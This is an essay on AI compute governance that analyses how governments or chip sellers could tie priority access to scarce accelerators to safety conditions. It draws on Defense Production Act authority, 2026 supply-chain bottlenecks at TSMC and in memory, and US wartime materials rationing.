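# Using priority allocation of scarce AI compute to condition training on safety practices

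## Rationed compute as a lever on AI safety

Compute is the computing power that AI developers use to build and run their models. It comes from accelerators, chips designed for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's data center graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Buyers often want more accelerators than manufacturers can deliver, so someone has to decide who gets them first. This allocator may be a government office, a chip seller or a cloud provider, which rents out computers over the internet.

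Some writers on AI policy have pointed out that an allocator could require developers to meet a safety condition to get chips sooner, or to get them at all. A developer might have to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or guard the model against theft. As far as anyone has reported, no government has run such a scheme for AI.

### Training, inference and the chips behind them

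A model's life has two main phases, training and inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), now the standard case for governing AI through its hardware, describes both. In training, a developer runs a huge amount of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. In inference, the finished model takes a new input and produces an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. One training run takes far more compute than producing one answer. But popular models have millions of users, and most of the industry's AI compute already went to inference when the paper appeared. Amazon's cloud business had put inference at 90 percent of its own workload.

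Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, have made much of their progress by using more chips. The compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years, according to Sastry and colleagues. The amount of compute a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more, so developers made up the difference by spending more and building bigger clusters. Their dependence on chips would give an allocator leverage over them.

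Within such a company, different uses compete for the same chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) divides these uses into serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. The split at a frontier developer can differ greatly from Amazon's. According to one lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan notes that Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves among these uses. An allocator that released accelerators for safety research therefore could not be sure that the company would keep using them for that purpose.

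### Why compute and not data or algorithms

Data, algorithms and skilled people matter to AI as much as compute does, but Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of the four to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a few companies dominate its supply chain.

Large AI clusters are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, which Amazon announced around the time of the paper, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. Data centers that use this much power need permits and power lines, and they are visible in satellite images. But the images don't show what the computers inside are doing, and most large data centers also do plenty of work unrelated to AI.

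An AI accelerator is excludable, meaning that its holder can keep others from using it, for example by unplugging it. While one customer is using it, nobody else can. But once a researcher publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it almost for free. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is also easy to count. An inspector can tally chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, but nobody has a comparable unit for a research team's talent. Counting has become a little harder as inference has grown, because memory and the links between chips matter there too. *Our latest work*, a running list from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, includes a November 2026 index that compares inference hardware on these measures as well as raw speed.

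One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for designing data-center GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A rule applied to any of these firms would therefore affect nearly every frontier developer.

The paper rates compute "high" on all four properties and rates no other input above "medium" on any. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but the ordering is hard to dispute. They leave open whether control over chips amounts to control over safety, because all four properties belong to the hardware. The properties make it possible to tell who has how much compute, but not whether the owner tests its models properly.

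### Four ways to share out too few chips

A seller or a government can decide who gets a scarce good by price, by place in the queue (priority), by fixed quantities (allocation) or by permission (licensing). These methods give different results, though people often call them all "rationing".

Suppose a seller has 10,000 accelerators this quarter and three buyers want 17,000 between them. A rich developer wants 8,000, offers the most money and ordered first, but it has refused a safety condition. A careful developer wants 6,000, offers somewhat less, ordered a week later and has accepted the condition. A defense contractor wants 3,000, offers the least and ordered last.

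| Rule | Rich developer | Careful developer | Defense contractor | Unsold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price: highest offer first | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Priority: defense orders first, then order of arrival | 7,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Allocation: the government fixes each share | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Licensing: only buyers with a permit, which the rich developer lacks | 0 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

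The careful developer does worst under priority. It gets none of the 2,000 chips it would have bought on the open market, because defense orders come first and good conduct doesn't improve a buyer's place in the queue. An allocator that wanted to reward safety would have to move the careful developer up as well. The contractor would then get 3,000 chips, the careful developer 6,000 and the rich developer the remaining 1,000. The rich developer would still be penalized for refusing the condition, but less than under the license, which leaves it with nothing even when 1,000 chips go unallocated.

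If the seller finds another 7,000 chips, it can fill every order, and a place at the front of the queue is worth nothing. The license still excludes the rich developer. A fixed share could too, but without a shortage it would effectively be a license. A safety condition attached to priority therefore works only while chips are short, whereas one attached to a license can work at any time.

American law treats these tools separately. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a new rule on energy supplies, has separate provisions for rated orders, which a supplier must fill before ordinary ones, and allocation orders, by which the government decides how much of a material, service or facility goes to which use. Export controls work by permission. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centers in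 countries under a US arms embargo and requires licenses for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

Sastry and colleagues discuss a mixed approach, in which a government "compute reserve" would buy most of the leading chips at market prices, perhaps using US defense powers to have its orders served first, and then resell them or rent them out. The reserve could turn away buyers it had not vetted. They contrast it with a simple cap on chip production, which would raise prices without helping the government choose who gets the chips.

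### The 2024 proposal

The most direct suggestion for joining rationing to safety in the United States came from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organization. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) asked how far the government could go toward tracking and licensing AI hardware and the training and release of frontier models without a new act of Congress. They concluded that existing law could not support a complete system but might support parts of one, and they listed the Defense Production Act (DPA) first among the relevant authorities. This 1950 law lets the president direct parts of private industry to promote the national defense.

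They sketched two ways to use priority allocation. The government could allocate scarce hardware such as chips to companies that met licensing requirements, or it could order companies that did not meet them to put other work ahead of developing potentially dangerous frontier models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, would write the requirements.

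In the example above, allocation would give the rich developer its 4,000 chips only if it accepted the condition. If it refused, the government could pass them to the careful developer. Allocation would affect only chips the rich developer did not yet have. The order to put other work first would also apply to chips it already had. It would keep its cluster but might have to run, say, a defense agency's simulations on it before its own training jobs. For a company that has just finished a large build-out, the threat of such an order is probably more serious than the threat of losing new chips. Bullock and colleagues devoted only one sentence to the scheme and did not say what the licensing requirements would contain.

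Bullock and colleagues thought it "reasonably likely" that these DPA powers would play some part in AI oversight, but they called this use "unprecedentedly aggressive" and unlikely. Recent administrations had been reluctant to use the powers fully. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies used priority ratings to speed up production of masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies. That is the traditional purpose of the ratings, whereas the AI scheme would hold some production back. According to the memo, the government last used the allocation power before the end of the Cold War. In a later commentary, however, LawAI credits both the Trump and Biden administrations with using the DPA's compulsory powers to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic.

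On the other side, Bullock and colleagues cite official guidance that the priority and allocation powers can be used to protect against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters, all of which writers on AI risk connect with frontier models. The reluctance may be fading too. *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* (Haslam, 2026) relays a report that Pentagon leaders considered using the DPA to press Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive after his resignation. Considering this use of the law is far from carrying it out, and AI safety was not the purpose, but officials willing to consider it might not find the LawAI scheme so outlandish.

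There are other grounds for doubt besides legal caution. Sastry and colleagues list objections to licensing large amounts of compute, including that it would shut out new competitors, centralize power and let established companies capture the regulator.

### What the proposal needs in order to work

Any version of the scheme depends on a shortage of compute, a legal power to ration it, a safety condition that somebody can check, and few ways to get compute without going through the allocator.

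The shortage looks real. Sastry and colleagues reported that in 2024 even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets were waiting months or years for large orders. Two years later, supply was still tight and the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Developers that have to wait can quickly fall behind. OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year, so a developer that started with the same amount and added none for a year would end up with about a quarter as much as OpenAI.

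Even when new chips are scarce, a developer may be able to rent compute that already exists. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied frontier developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest was used for other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. A developer with low priority for new accelerators could bid for some of that compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center owned by its rival xAI, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s. This option may not last. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 percent of the world's compute and their share keeps growing because their compute grows a third faster than the total, they would have about 80 percent within five years. By then their growth would depend almost entirely on new production, which would give an allocator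 of new chips much more leverage.

The question of legal authority arises mainly for governments. In the United States, the answer depends on how broadly the DPA can be read, which lawyers dispute. A chip seller or cloud provider that preferred careful customers would instead rely on its contracts and its willingness to turn down revenue.

Checking compliance may well be the hardest part. An allocator can verify that it delivered 4,000 accelerators far more easily than it can verify that the buyer uses them responsibly. Even a numerical condition, such as a minimum share of compute for safety research, is hard to check. OpenAI made a pledge of this kind in 2023, promising 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far to work on aligning superintelligent AI. Cloud providers can tell training from inference, as Gan notes, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research,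 and honest safety research can make models more capable. A related proposal from the think tank IFP has the same problem. It would offer incentives to shift resources from dangerous kinds of automated AI research, once they passed a set threshold, to safety work or wider use of AI, so somebody would have to classify each activity. Conditions with a visible product, such as a completed test or an outside audit, are easier to enforce, though they may capture less of what matters.

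The incentive to evade the rules grows as the shortage tightens. A developer refused compute might divert chips through a third party or train abroad. It might also wait, since better algorithms and cheaper hardware lower the compute needed for any given ability. This also makes any fixed compute threshold (the amount of training compute above which a rule applies) less useful. Sastry and colleagues add that small specialized models, which need little compute, can also be dangerous. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favor building the capacity to halt frontier AI altogether, which would require control over chips. They observe that frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips today but that this could change, and they list the viability of compute governance among the open questions.

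## How scarce accelerators are shared out and where a rule could act

Several companies handle an accelerator before a developer can train a model on it. A factory makes the chip, a packaging line joins it to memory, a designer such as Nvidia sells it, and a cloud provider or the developer installs it in a data center. In late 2026 capacity was short at every step, so each company had to choose whom to serve first. A government that wanted to favor careful developers would have to change at least one of those choices.

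### From the wafer to the data center

At the factory stage, TSMC decides which customers get capacity. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's most advanced production processes, 3nm and 2nm, were short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia and Apple dominated the available capacity, but TSMC was adjusting the shares as orders changed, and Amazon's chip-design unit, Annapurna, got more 3nm capacity after sending TSMC more designs. Because most of Apple's chips go into phones and computers, an order to make more accelerators could take capacity from consumer electronics as well as from other AI companies.

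TSMC also controls most of the packaging. Its method, CoWoS, mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a silicon base so data can move between them quickly. In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month (wafers are the silicon discs that carry the chips) by the end of 2026, with 260,000 planned by 2028. Chip designers that can't wait are looking at Intel's rival packaging method and smaller packaging firms such as Amkor.

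The memory beside the processor is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep an accelerator busy. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's advanced memory, so they decide who gets it. *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 SK hynix had sold out through 2029 and Micron had presold at least $150 billion of supply.

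Nvidia buys wafers, packaging and memory, and then decides which customers get the finished systems. It commits to purchases years ahead to secure its supplies. Its supply commitments rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in the three months to January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). By November, its commitments to suppliers and customers together had reached $540 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Smaller designers can't buy the capacity Nvidia has reserved, so Nvidia also helps to decide who gets served earlier in the supply chain.

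Nvidia's customers include the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and the neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave that mostly rent out accelerators. These cloud companies then choose which developers to rent to. In August 2026 Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) described its chips as "fully utilized across every cloud we serve", so a developer without a contract has little to rent.

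The chips also need data centers to run in. Huang told investors in August 2026 that land, power and building shells were "often two to three years out", according to SiliconANGLE. Utilities, grid operators and landlords share the decision about who gets them, and Nvidia has begun to take part too. Jon Peddie Research reports that Nvidia has signed data center leases of about 15 years, which it expects to pass on to third parties. A company that receives one of these leases can install chips well before a competitor that starts looking for land today.

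### Which input is the bottleneck

The scarcest input limits how many accelerators can be made. If suppliers have memory for eight million accelerators and packaging for ten million, Nvidia and its rivals can finish only eight million. A designer that is first in the packaging queue gains nothing if it has no memory to package. A rule that moved a careful developer's order to the front of the queue at one step would therefore have to do the same at every other step where supply was short.

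In July 2026, TSMC seemed to be the tightest bottleneck in the supply chain. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, attributed continuing shortages at Nvidia and other chip companies to TSMC's advanced processes and packaging. Packaging capacity is growing fast, however. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported market rumors that TSMC would reach at least 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027, although the equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive.

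By the autumn, memory looked tighter. SK hynix reported in October that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could ship. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) adds that Nvidia had cut the memory speed it required for its new Vera Rubin systems by 13 percent so that more of the available memory would qualify. Nvidia probably wouldn't have weakened its flagship product if it could get all the fast memory it wanted.

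The twofold figure may overstate the shortage. Buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for too much, and the same buyer may ask all three manufacturers. Nvidia's own figures imply a milder shortage. On the August call, it reported that customers' forecasts pointed to "growth doubling next year", but that it expected growth of about 70 percent because it was short of supplies. If the forecasts meant that sales would double, Nvidia expected to fill about 85 percent of the demand (1.7 divided by 2).

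A 15 percent shortage can still do a lot of damage to one buyer. If Nvidia cut every order equally, each customer would lose 15 percent of its order. But if Nvidia put a developer responsible for a tenth of total demand at the back of the queue, that developer would get nothing, and Nvidia still couldn't fill all the other orders. The threat behind a safety condition therefore depends at least as much on who bears the shortage as on its size.

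Memory will probably limit how many accelerators manufacturers can deliver in 2027. By the end of the decade the limit might instead be power, because preparing a new site takes longer than getting packaging equipment delivered. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia warned that shortages of data centers, energy or capital could hurt its sales, and said that expanding energy capacity takes several years. A developer with first claim on chips but no power for them would be unable to use them.

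### Whether the fall in AI shares has loosened demand

Suppliers' figures show little sign so far that buyers cancelled or delayed orders after shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 110 percent more than a year earlier. That quarter closed before the worst of the fall, so Nvidia's outlook is better evidence. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that on November 17 the company raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from about 70 to about 75 percent. By the earlier calculation, Nvidia would then fill about 88 percent of demand, and the shortage would ease slightly because of more supply, not fewer orders.

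Memory buyers also kept signing long-term contracts despite the worries about the stock market. The Korea Daily's *memory semiconductor LTA* (2026) describes a "booking frenzy" for these contracts at the start of November. They are better evidence of demand than sellers' statements, because customers risk their own money when they sign for several years and often pay in advance.

If credit becomes scarce, the queue for chips will get shorter as companies drop out, starting with those that have the least money. A place at the front would then be worth less to everyone who remained. Hyperscalers can pay for chips out of their profits, but many neoclouds depend on lenders and investors. In Nvidia's quarter to July, sales to hyperscalers grew 13 percent over the previous quarter and sales to everyone else grew 25 percent, according to the venture investor Tunguz. Over the same period, customers'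 average time to pay lengthened from 45 to 60 days. In October, Nvidia was in talks to support the neocloud Firmus, which had just failed to list its shares, as Dina (2026) reports in *Huang*.

### How sellers choose their customers

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described the chip supply chain as "highly inelastic", meaning that higher prices produce little extra supply in the short run. Sellers do raise prices, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* suggests. But when they can't make more in time, they also have to choose among customers willing to pay, and they usually favor those that commit early and for long periods and pay up front.

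The memory makers' allocation for 2027 shows how this works. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reports that much of the negotiation was over by early August 2026. *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the same talks, describes the procedure. Each manufacturer set its customers' quotas internally, then told them what they would get, typically 60 to 70 percent of what they had wanted. Cloud and AI companies came first, so makers of phones and PCs lost out. Deposits replaced ordinary orders. Some buyers never learned that July and August were the decisive months, and those who knew kept quiet because they feared that more applicants would reduce their shares.

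Memory makers have committed up to 70 percent of their capacity under three- to five-year agreements (Han, 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*). SK hynix had such agreements with 14 customers in October, up from ten a quarter earlier, and they covered more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. A safety condition that started in 2027 and applied only to new contracts would miss much of the memory made in its first two years. To cover that memory, a government would need the power to displace existing orders.

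Further down the chain, buyers and sellers measure deals by the power the chips will draw, in gigawatts. In 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply at least 10 gigawatts of systems to OpenAI and an initial 1 gigawatt to Anthropic. Such plans give a developer some assurance of supply, but most are less firm than a purchase order.

Nvidia also invests in the companies that buy from it. Tunguz counted $101 billion of shares in AI startups and neoclouds that were also its customers. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares the company to a central bank for its part of the industry. In August 2026 Nvidia announced plans with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI data centers. Nvidia's backing lets a neocloud borrow more, build sooner and order more chips, and a neocloud may never be able to order chips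 without it.

In the largest of these arrangements, Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for a data center campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease, and OpenAI promised in exchange that the campus would use only Nvidia equipment, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Jon Peddie Research quotes Nvidia's own description, which allows "limited exceptions" and puts the site at about 4.25 gigawatts under 20-year leases. The guarantee starts only once the financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way. Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

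A seller can already get a frontier developer to accept a condition in return for compute, and can release its support in stages as the developer meets the terms. But a condition about whose hardware the developer uses is much easier to enforce than a safety condition. An inspector can easily check who made the servers, and Nvidia profits directly when the condition is met. Nvidia would gain far less by insisting that OpenAI test its models well, and might lose the customer to a less demanding seller.

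Some developers reduce their dependence on Nvidia by designing their own chips. Google trains its Gemini models on its TPUs, and Amazon has Annapurna's accelerators. These developers don't have to wait for Nvidia to supply those chips, but they still compete for capacity at TSMC and the memory makers. Shares of TSMC's capacity can shift considerably. Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS packaging to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026).

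### Fairness and competition law

In February 2024 Huang told investors that Nvidia did its best to allocate chips fairly and tried not to send them to customers whose data centers were not ready. Readiness is a sensible test, since an accelerator is of no use in storage, but it favors companies that already have land and power, which are mostly the rich ones. Nvidia has not published a formula that would let customers check their place in the queue.

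Competition authorities have looked at several of these practices. In a June 2024 opinion, the French authority warned that chip suppliers might restrict supply, impose unfair terms or discriminate among customers, and it raised concerns about Nvidia's investments in cloud providers such as CoreWeave. In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia gave better supply and prices to buyers who used only its technology. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit. In January 2025, a US Federal Trade Commission staff report found that OpenAI and Anthropic had to spend much of the money that big cloud providers invested in them on those investors' cloud services.

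China's market regulator went further when it approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, requiring Nvidia to keep supplying accelerators to China on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's antimonopoly law. Governments have already told a chip seller how to treat its customers, but to protect competition rather than safety.

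These cases could complicate a voluntary scheme. If Nvidia alone decided to serve careful developers first, a rejected customer could complain of discrimination, particularly if Nvidia owned shares in the developers it served first. If several sellers agreed on the same condition, they might look like a cartel. A government rule would protect them better, because they would be following an order that applied to all of them.

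### Comparing the control points

A good step to regulate would involve few firms, reach most frontier training and fall under US law. No step meets all three criteria equally well. Companies disclose little about which chips trained which models, so the entries on reach below are rough judgments for developers outside China.

| Control point | Firms to supervise | Frontier training reached | Under US law? |
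|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and packaging | One dominant firm, TSMC | Nearly all | Mostly not; TSMC is Taiwanese, with plants in Arizona |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three | Nearly all | Micron is; Samsung and SK hynix are South Korean |
| Chip design | About four: Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD | Nearly all, if the rule covers chips a company designs for itself | Yes |
| Cloud providers | A few hyperscalers and many neoclouds | Much of it, but not clusters that developers run themselves | Yes for US companies; less clear for foreign ones |
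| Land and power | Many utilities and landlords | All training at US sites that need new power | Yes, though much of the law is state law |

TSMC would be the obvious place to apply a rule if it were American, since one office could track all its orders. Washington has some influence over foreign factories through export licensing, but directing how a Taiwanese company serves its American customers would go beyond that. TSMC's plants in Arizona don't fully solve this problem, because some of the wafers may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, as AsiaAI.FYI notes. TSMC also may not know whether the chips it makes for Nvidia will go to OpenAI or to an advertising company.

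Memory has the same two weaknesses, and a rule there would have more side effects. According to Faisal, AI data centers will take more than 70 percent of the high-end memory chips made in 2026, which leaves other industries competing for the rest. A mistake in allocating memory could stop production at carmakers that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

Chip design seems the best place for a rule on new supply. The few firms involved are American, know their direct customers, and together provide nearly all the accelerators that Western frontier developers train on. But Google trains on TPUs it designs itself, so a rule that covered only sales would exempt one of the biggest frontier developers while binding competitors that buy from Nvidia. The rule would also need a way to track chips after delivery, since Nvidia may sell to a neocloud that then rents them to a developer Nvidia has never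 dealt with.

Cloud providers are closest to the developer. They know who is renting and can sometimes tell what kind of work a customer is doing, which is why proposals for customer checks focus on them. Unlike factories and chip designers, they also control accelerators that are already running. But there are many more cloud providers than factories or chip designers, and a developer rich enough to build its own data center can avoid them.

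### New chips and the installed stock

A rule that applies only to new chips covers none of the installed stock on the day it takes effect. Suppose companies worldwide have 10 million accelerators installed that day and the stock doubles every year. After one year they have 20 million, and the rule covers the 10 million new ones, or half. After two years they have 40 million, and it covers 30 million, or three quarters. More generally, if the stock grows by a factor *g* each year and nobody retires any chips, the rule covers a share of 1 − 1/*g*^*t* after *t* years.

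| Time since the rule began | Stock grows 50% a year | Stock doubles each year | Stock quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 years | 56% | 75% | 94% |
| 3 years | 70% | 88% | 98% |

Long-term contracts slow this down. If the rule in the example exempts every chip that buyers have already ordered, and those orders take up the first two years of production, it covers no chips until the third year. At the end of that year it covers 40 million chips out of 80 million, the same coverage it would have reached after one year without the exemption.

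The uncovered chips are enough to train a powerful model. A site the size of Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, the site would perform 10^26 operations, a common compute threshold, in about ten days. A developer with such a site could refuse the condition, give up its place in the queue for new chips and still train a model above the threshold within a month.

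The developer would later fall behind rivals that kept adding chips. That prospect might well persuade a developer that plans several years ahead to comply, though less so if it can rent older chips, smuggle in new ones or find a foreign supplier. It would do little to deter a developer that expects its next training run to be decisive. To influence that run, a government would have to impose conditions on chips already in use, either through the cloud provider that rents them out or through an order to the company that operates them.

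## How wartime governments allocated scarce materials

In the First World War, US officials ranked orders by their importance to the war. They did so again in the Second World War, but a high rank stopped guaranteeing delivery, so they began rationing steel, copper and aluminum by the ton. In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt also let officials withdraw priorities from employers who defied labor rulings, which is probably the closest precedent for withholding chips from a developer that neglects safety.

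### The War Industries Board

In June 1916 Congress passed the National Defense Act, which required manufacturers to give priority to government orders for military material, according to Financial History (2017). The act did little to resolve conflicts between military orders. After the United States entered the war in April 1917, Army and Navy bureaus competed for the same materials and factories, drove up prices and clogged the railroads, according to a U.S. Army history. President Woodrow Wilson created the War Industries Board that July to bring order to the buying. The financier Bernard Baruch became its chairman in March 1918.

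The board's main tool was the priority certificate. A shipyard that needed steel plate for a destroyer would apply to the board, which put the order in one of several classes. AA was for emergencies, A for other war work, and B, C and D for less urgent work. The board expected suppliers to fill higher-class orders first.

The government also obtained written pledges from manufacturers and dealers who wanted scarce materials. They promised to use the materials only for essential purposes and to sell them only to customers who made the same promise. An allocator of AI chips, such as Nvidia, could copy this arrangement by requiring a cloud provider to accept a safety condition and pass it on to every developer that rents the chips.

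Car makers tested the board's authority in 1918, when they resisted its demand to build fewer passenger cars. Baruch threatened to cut off their steel, and he could also threaten their coal and freight service through the wartime fuel and railroad agencies. The companies agreed to cut production. The threat to their coal mattered because a factory can't run without fuel, even if it has stockpiled steel. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be a threat to a data center's electricity, which would affect accelerators that the developer already owns. The war ended in November 1918, so nobody found out how long the car makers would have kept to the agreement.

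### Why priority ratings stopped working

The US government returned to a priority system in the summer of 1940, more than a year before it entered the Second World War. ibiblio's *Defensive War*, part of an official history by the US Bureau of the Budget, describes ratings that ran from A to C with ten steps in each. Suppliers had to fill higher-rated orders first, however long lower-rated buyers had been waiting.

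Officials soon gave too many orders the top rating. An official who rated a contract A-1 could not be blamed if it ran late, as Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, point out. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added AA and AAA above them. (Today's system has only two ratings, DO and DX.)

The ratings were also "extensible". A contractor with a rated order could put the same rating on whatever materials he thought he needed to fill it, and his suppliers could do the same. He gave up nothing by passing on a rating, so he had little reason to use it sparingly.

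After Pearl Harbor, money no longer limited military buying. Congress appropriated almost $100 billion within six months, and in the first half of 1942 military buyers signed more than $100 billion of contracts, more than the whole economy had produced in its best year. The new War Production Board had the legal power to control this buying, but its chairman, the former Sears executive Donald Nelson, left contracting to the armed services and let them assign priority ratings to their own orders. Other manufacturers had to apply to Washington for a rating, and in June 1942 as many as 130,000 applications arrived in a week.

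Suppose a mill can roll 10,000 tons of steel plate a month.

| Tons in one month | Top-rated orders | Lower-rated orders | Top-rated deliveries | Lower-rated deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ratings inflate | 6,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| After ratings inflate | 16,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

At first, a top rating guarantees delivery. Once too many orders carry that rating, it only puts the buyer in line behind earlier top-rated orders. If 16,000 tons of top-rated orders keep coming in each month, the mill's backlog grows by 6,000 tons a month and reaches 36,000 tons after six months. A new top-rated order then has to wait more than three and a half months, even if it is for an escort ship that the Navy needs at once. Adding a higher rating helps only while officials use it sparingly. If they move 12,000 of the 16,000 tons into it, the mill again can't fill all its highest-rated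 orders.

The problem is worse for products that need several scarce inputs. Suppose valves and motors are as scarce as the plate in the example, so that a top-rated order for any of the three has a 62.5 percent chance of being filled this month. If the three suppliers choose their customers independently, a shipyard has only about a 24 percent chance of getting all three (0.625 × 0.625 × 0.625). Most yards will have some parts sitting idle while they wait for the rest. An allocator that gave matching quantities of all three to the same yards could keep 62.5 percent of the yards working. Accelerators present the same problem because they need wafers, packaging and memory.

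In 1942, shortages briefly closed scores of production lines, and perhaps hundreds. Merchant shipbuilders took steel from the Navy, and the Navy took aluminum from aircraft makers. Locomotive plants switched to tanks when the country needed locomotives more. The official history on ibiblio describes a priority at the time as nothing more than a "hunting license". A War Production Board committee divided each quarter's materials among the main users, but the officials who issued priority ratings didn't keep within its figures, and the ratings had no expiry date.

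Rewarding a safety condition with priority could lead to the same problem. If all the frontier developers accepted the condition and together wanted more accelerators than manufacturers could make, priority would no longer guarantee chips to any of them. But the threat of losing priority could still be effective, because inflation also leaves buyers with lower ratings worse off. In the table, they go from getting half of what they ordered to getting nothing.

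### Cutting the orders and rationing by plant

Better priority ratings could not solve the problem of a war program that exceeded industry's capacity. ibiblio's *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same history, reports that in January 1942 the services' plans for the year came to about $60 billion, against an estimated capacity of about $40 billion. Industry beat the estimate by 10 percent but still fell far short of the plans. The Army's supply program for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, which was roughly what manufacturers delivered.

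Many of the requests were inflated. Supply officers overestimated how much steel a tank needed, and they asked for finished goods long before they could ship them. Inspectors found steel in some shipyards that workers could not have used for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed steel for escort vessels. The War Production Board had its own staff check the services' figures. An allocator of AI compute would need similar staff, since buyers of chips and memory may be padding their orders too. But it would have to judge private companies' business plans, whereas the Board could measure requests against a common military strategy.

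The Production Requirements Plan was the first replacement for the ratings. The board's predecessor, the Office of Production Management, had started it with a few volunteers in December 1941, and the board made it compulsory in June 1942. Each manufacturer reported its products, its orders and their ratings, and the metal it had in stock and would need. The board added up the requests, compared them with expected supply, divided the supply among military and civilian programs, and told each plant how much it could buy over the next three months.

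This let officials match a manufacturer's supply of one metal to its supply of another. Suppose a pump maker asks for 200 tons of steel and 100 tons of copper, and officials can spare only 60 tons of copper. Since every pump needs twice as much steel as copper, they give the pump maker 120 tons of steel and the other 80 to another manufacturer. Under the ratings, the pump maker might have received all 200 tons and stored what it couldn't use.

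The plan required an enormous amount of work. The official history puts its reach at some 30,000 metalworking plants from the third quarter of 1942 in one chapter, and at about 10,000 larger contractors from October in another. Critics argued that ordinary manufacturers could not fill out the forms because they didn't know which metals went into which rated products, and that parts makers seldom knew where their goods ended up. If the board lost a plant's papers, the plant might have to close, even if it made an essential bombsight part. The Army opposed the plan, perhaps partly because it would have replaced the Army's own rating system. The reports uncovered large excess stocks of metal, and production improved in many places, but by autumn the board was already preparing a successor.

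### The Controlled Materials Plan

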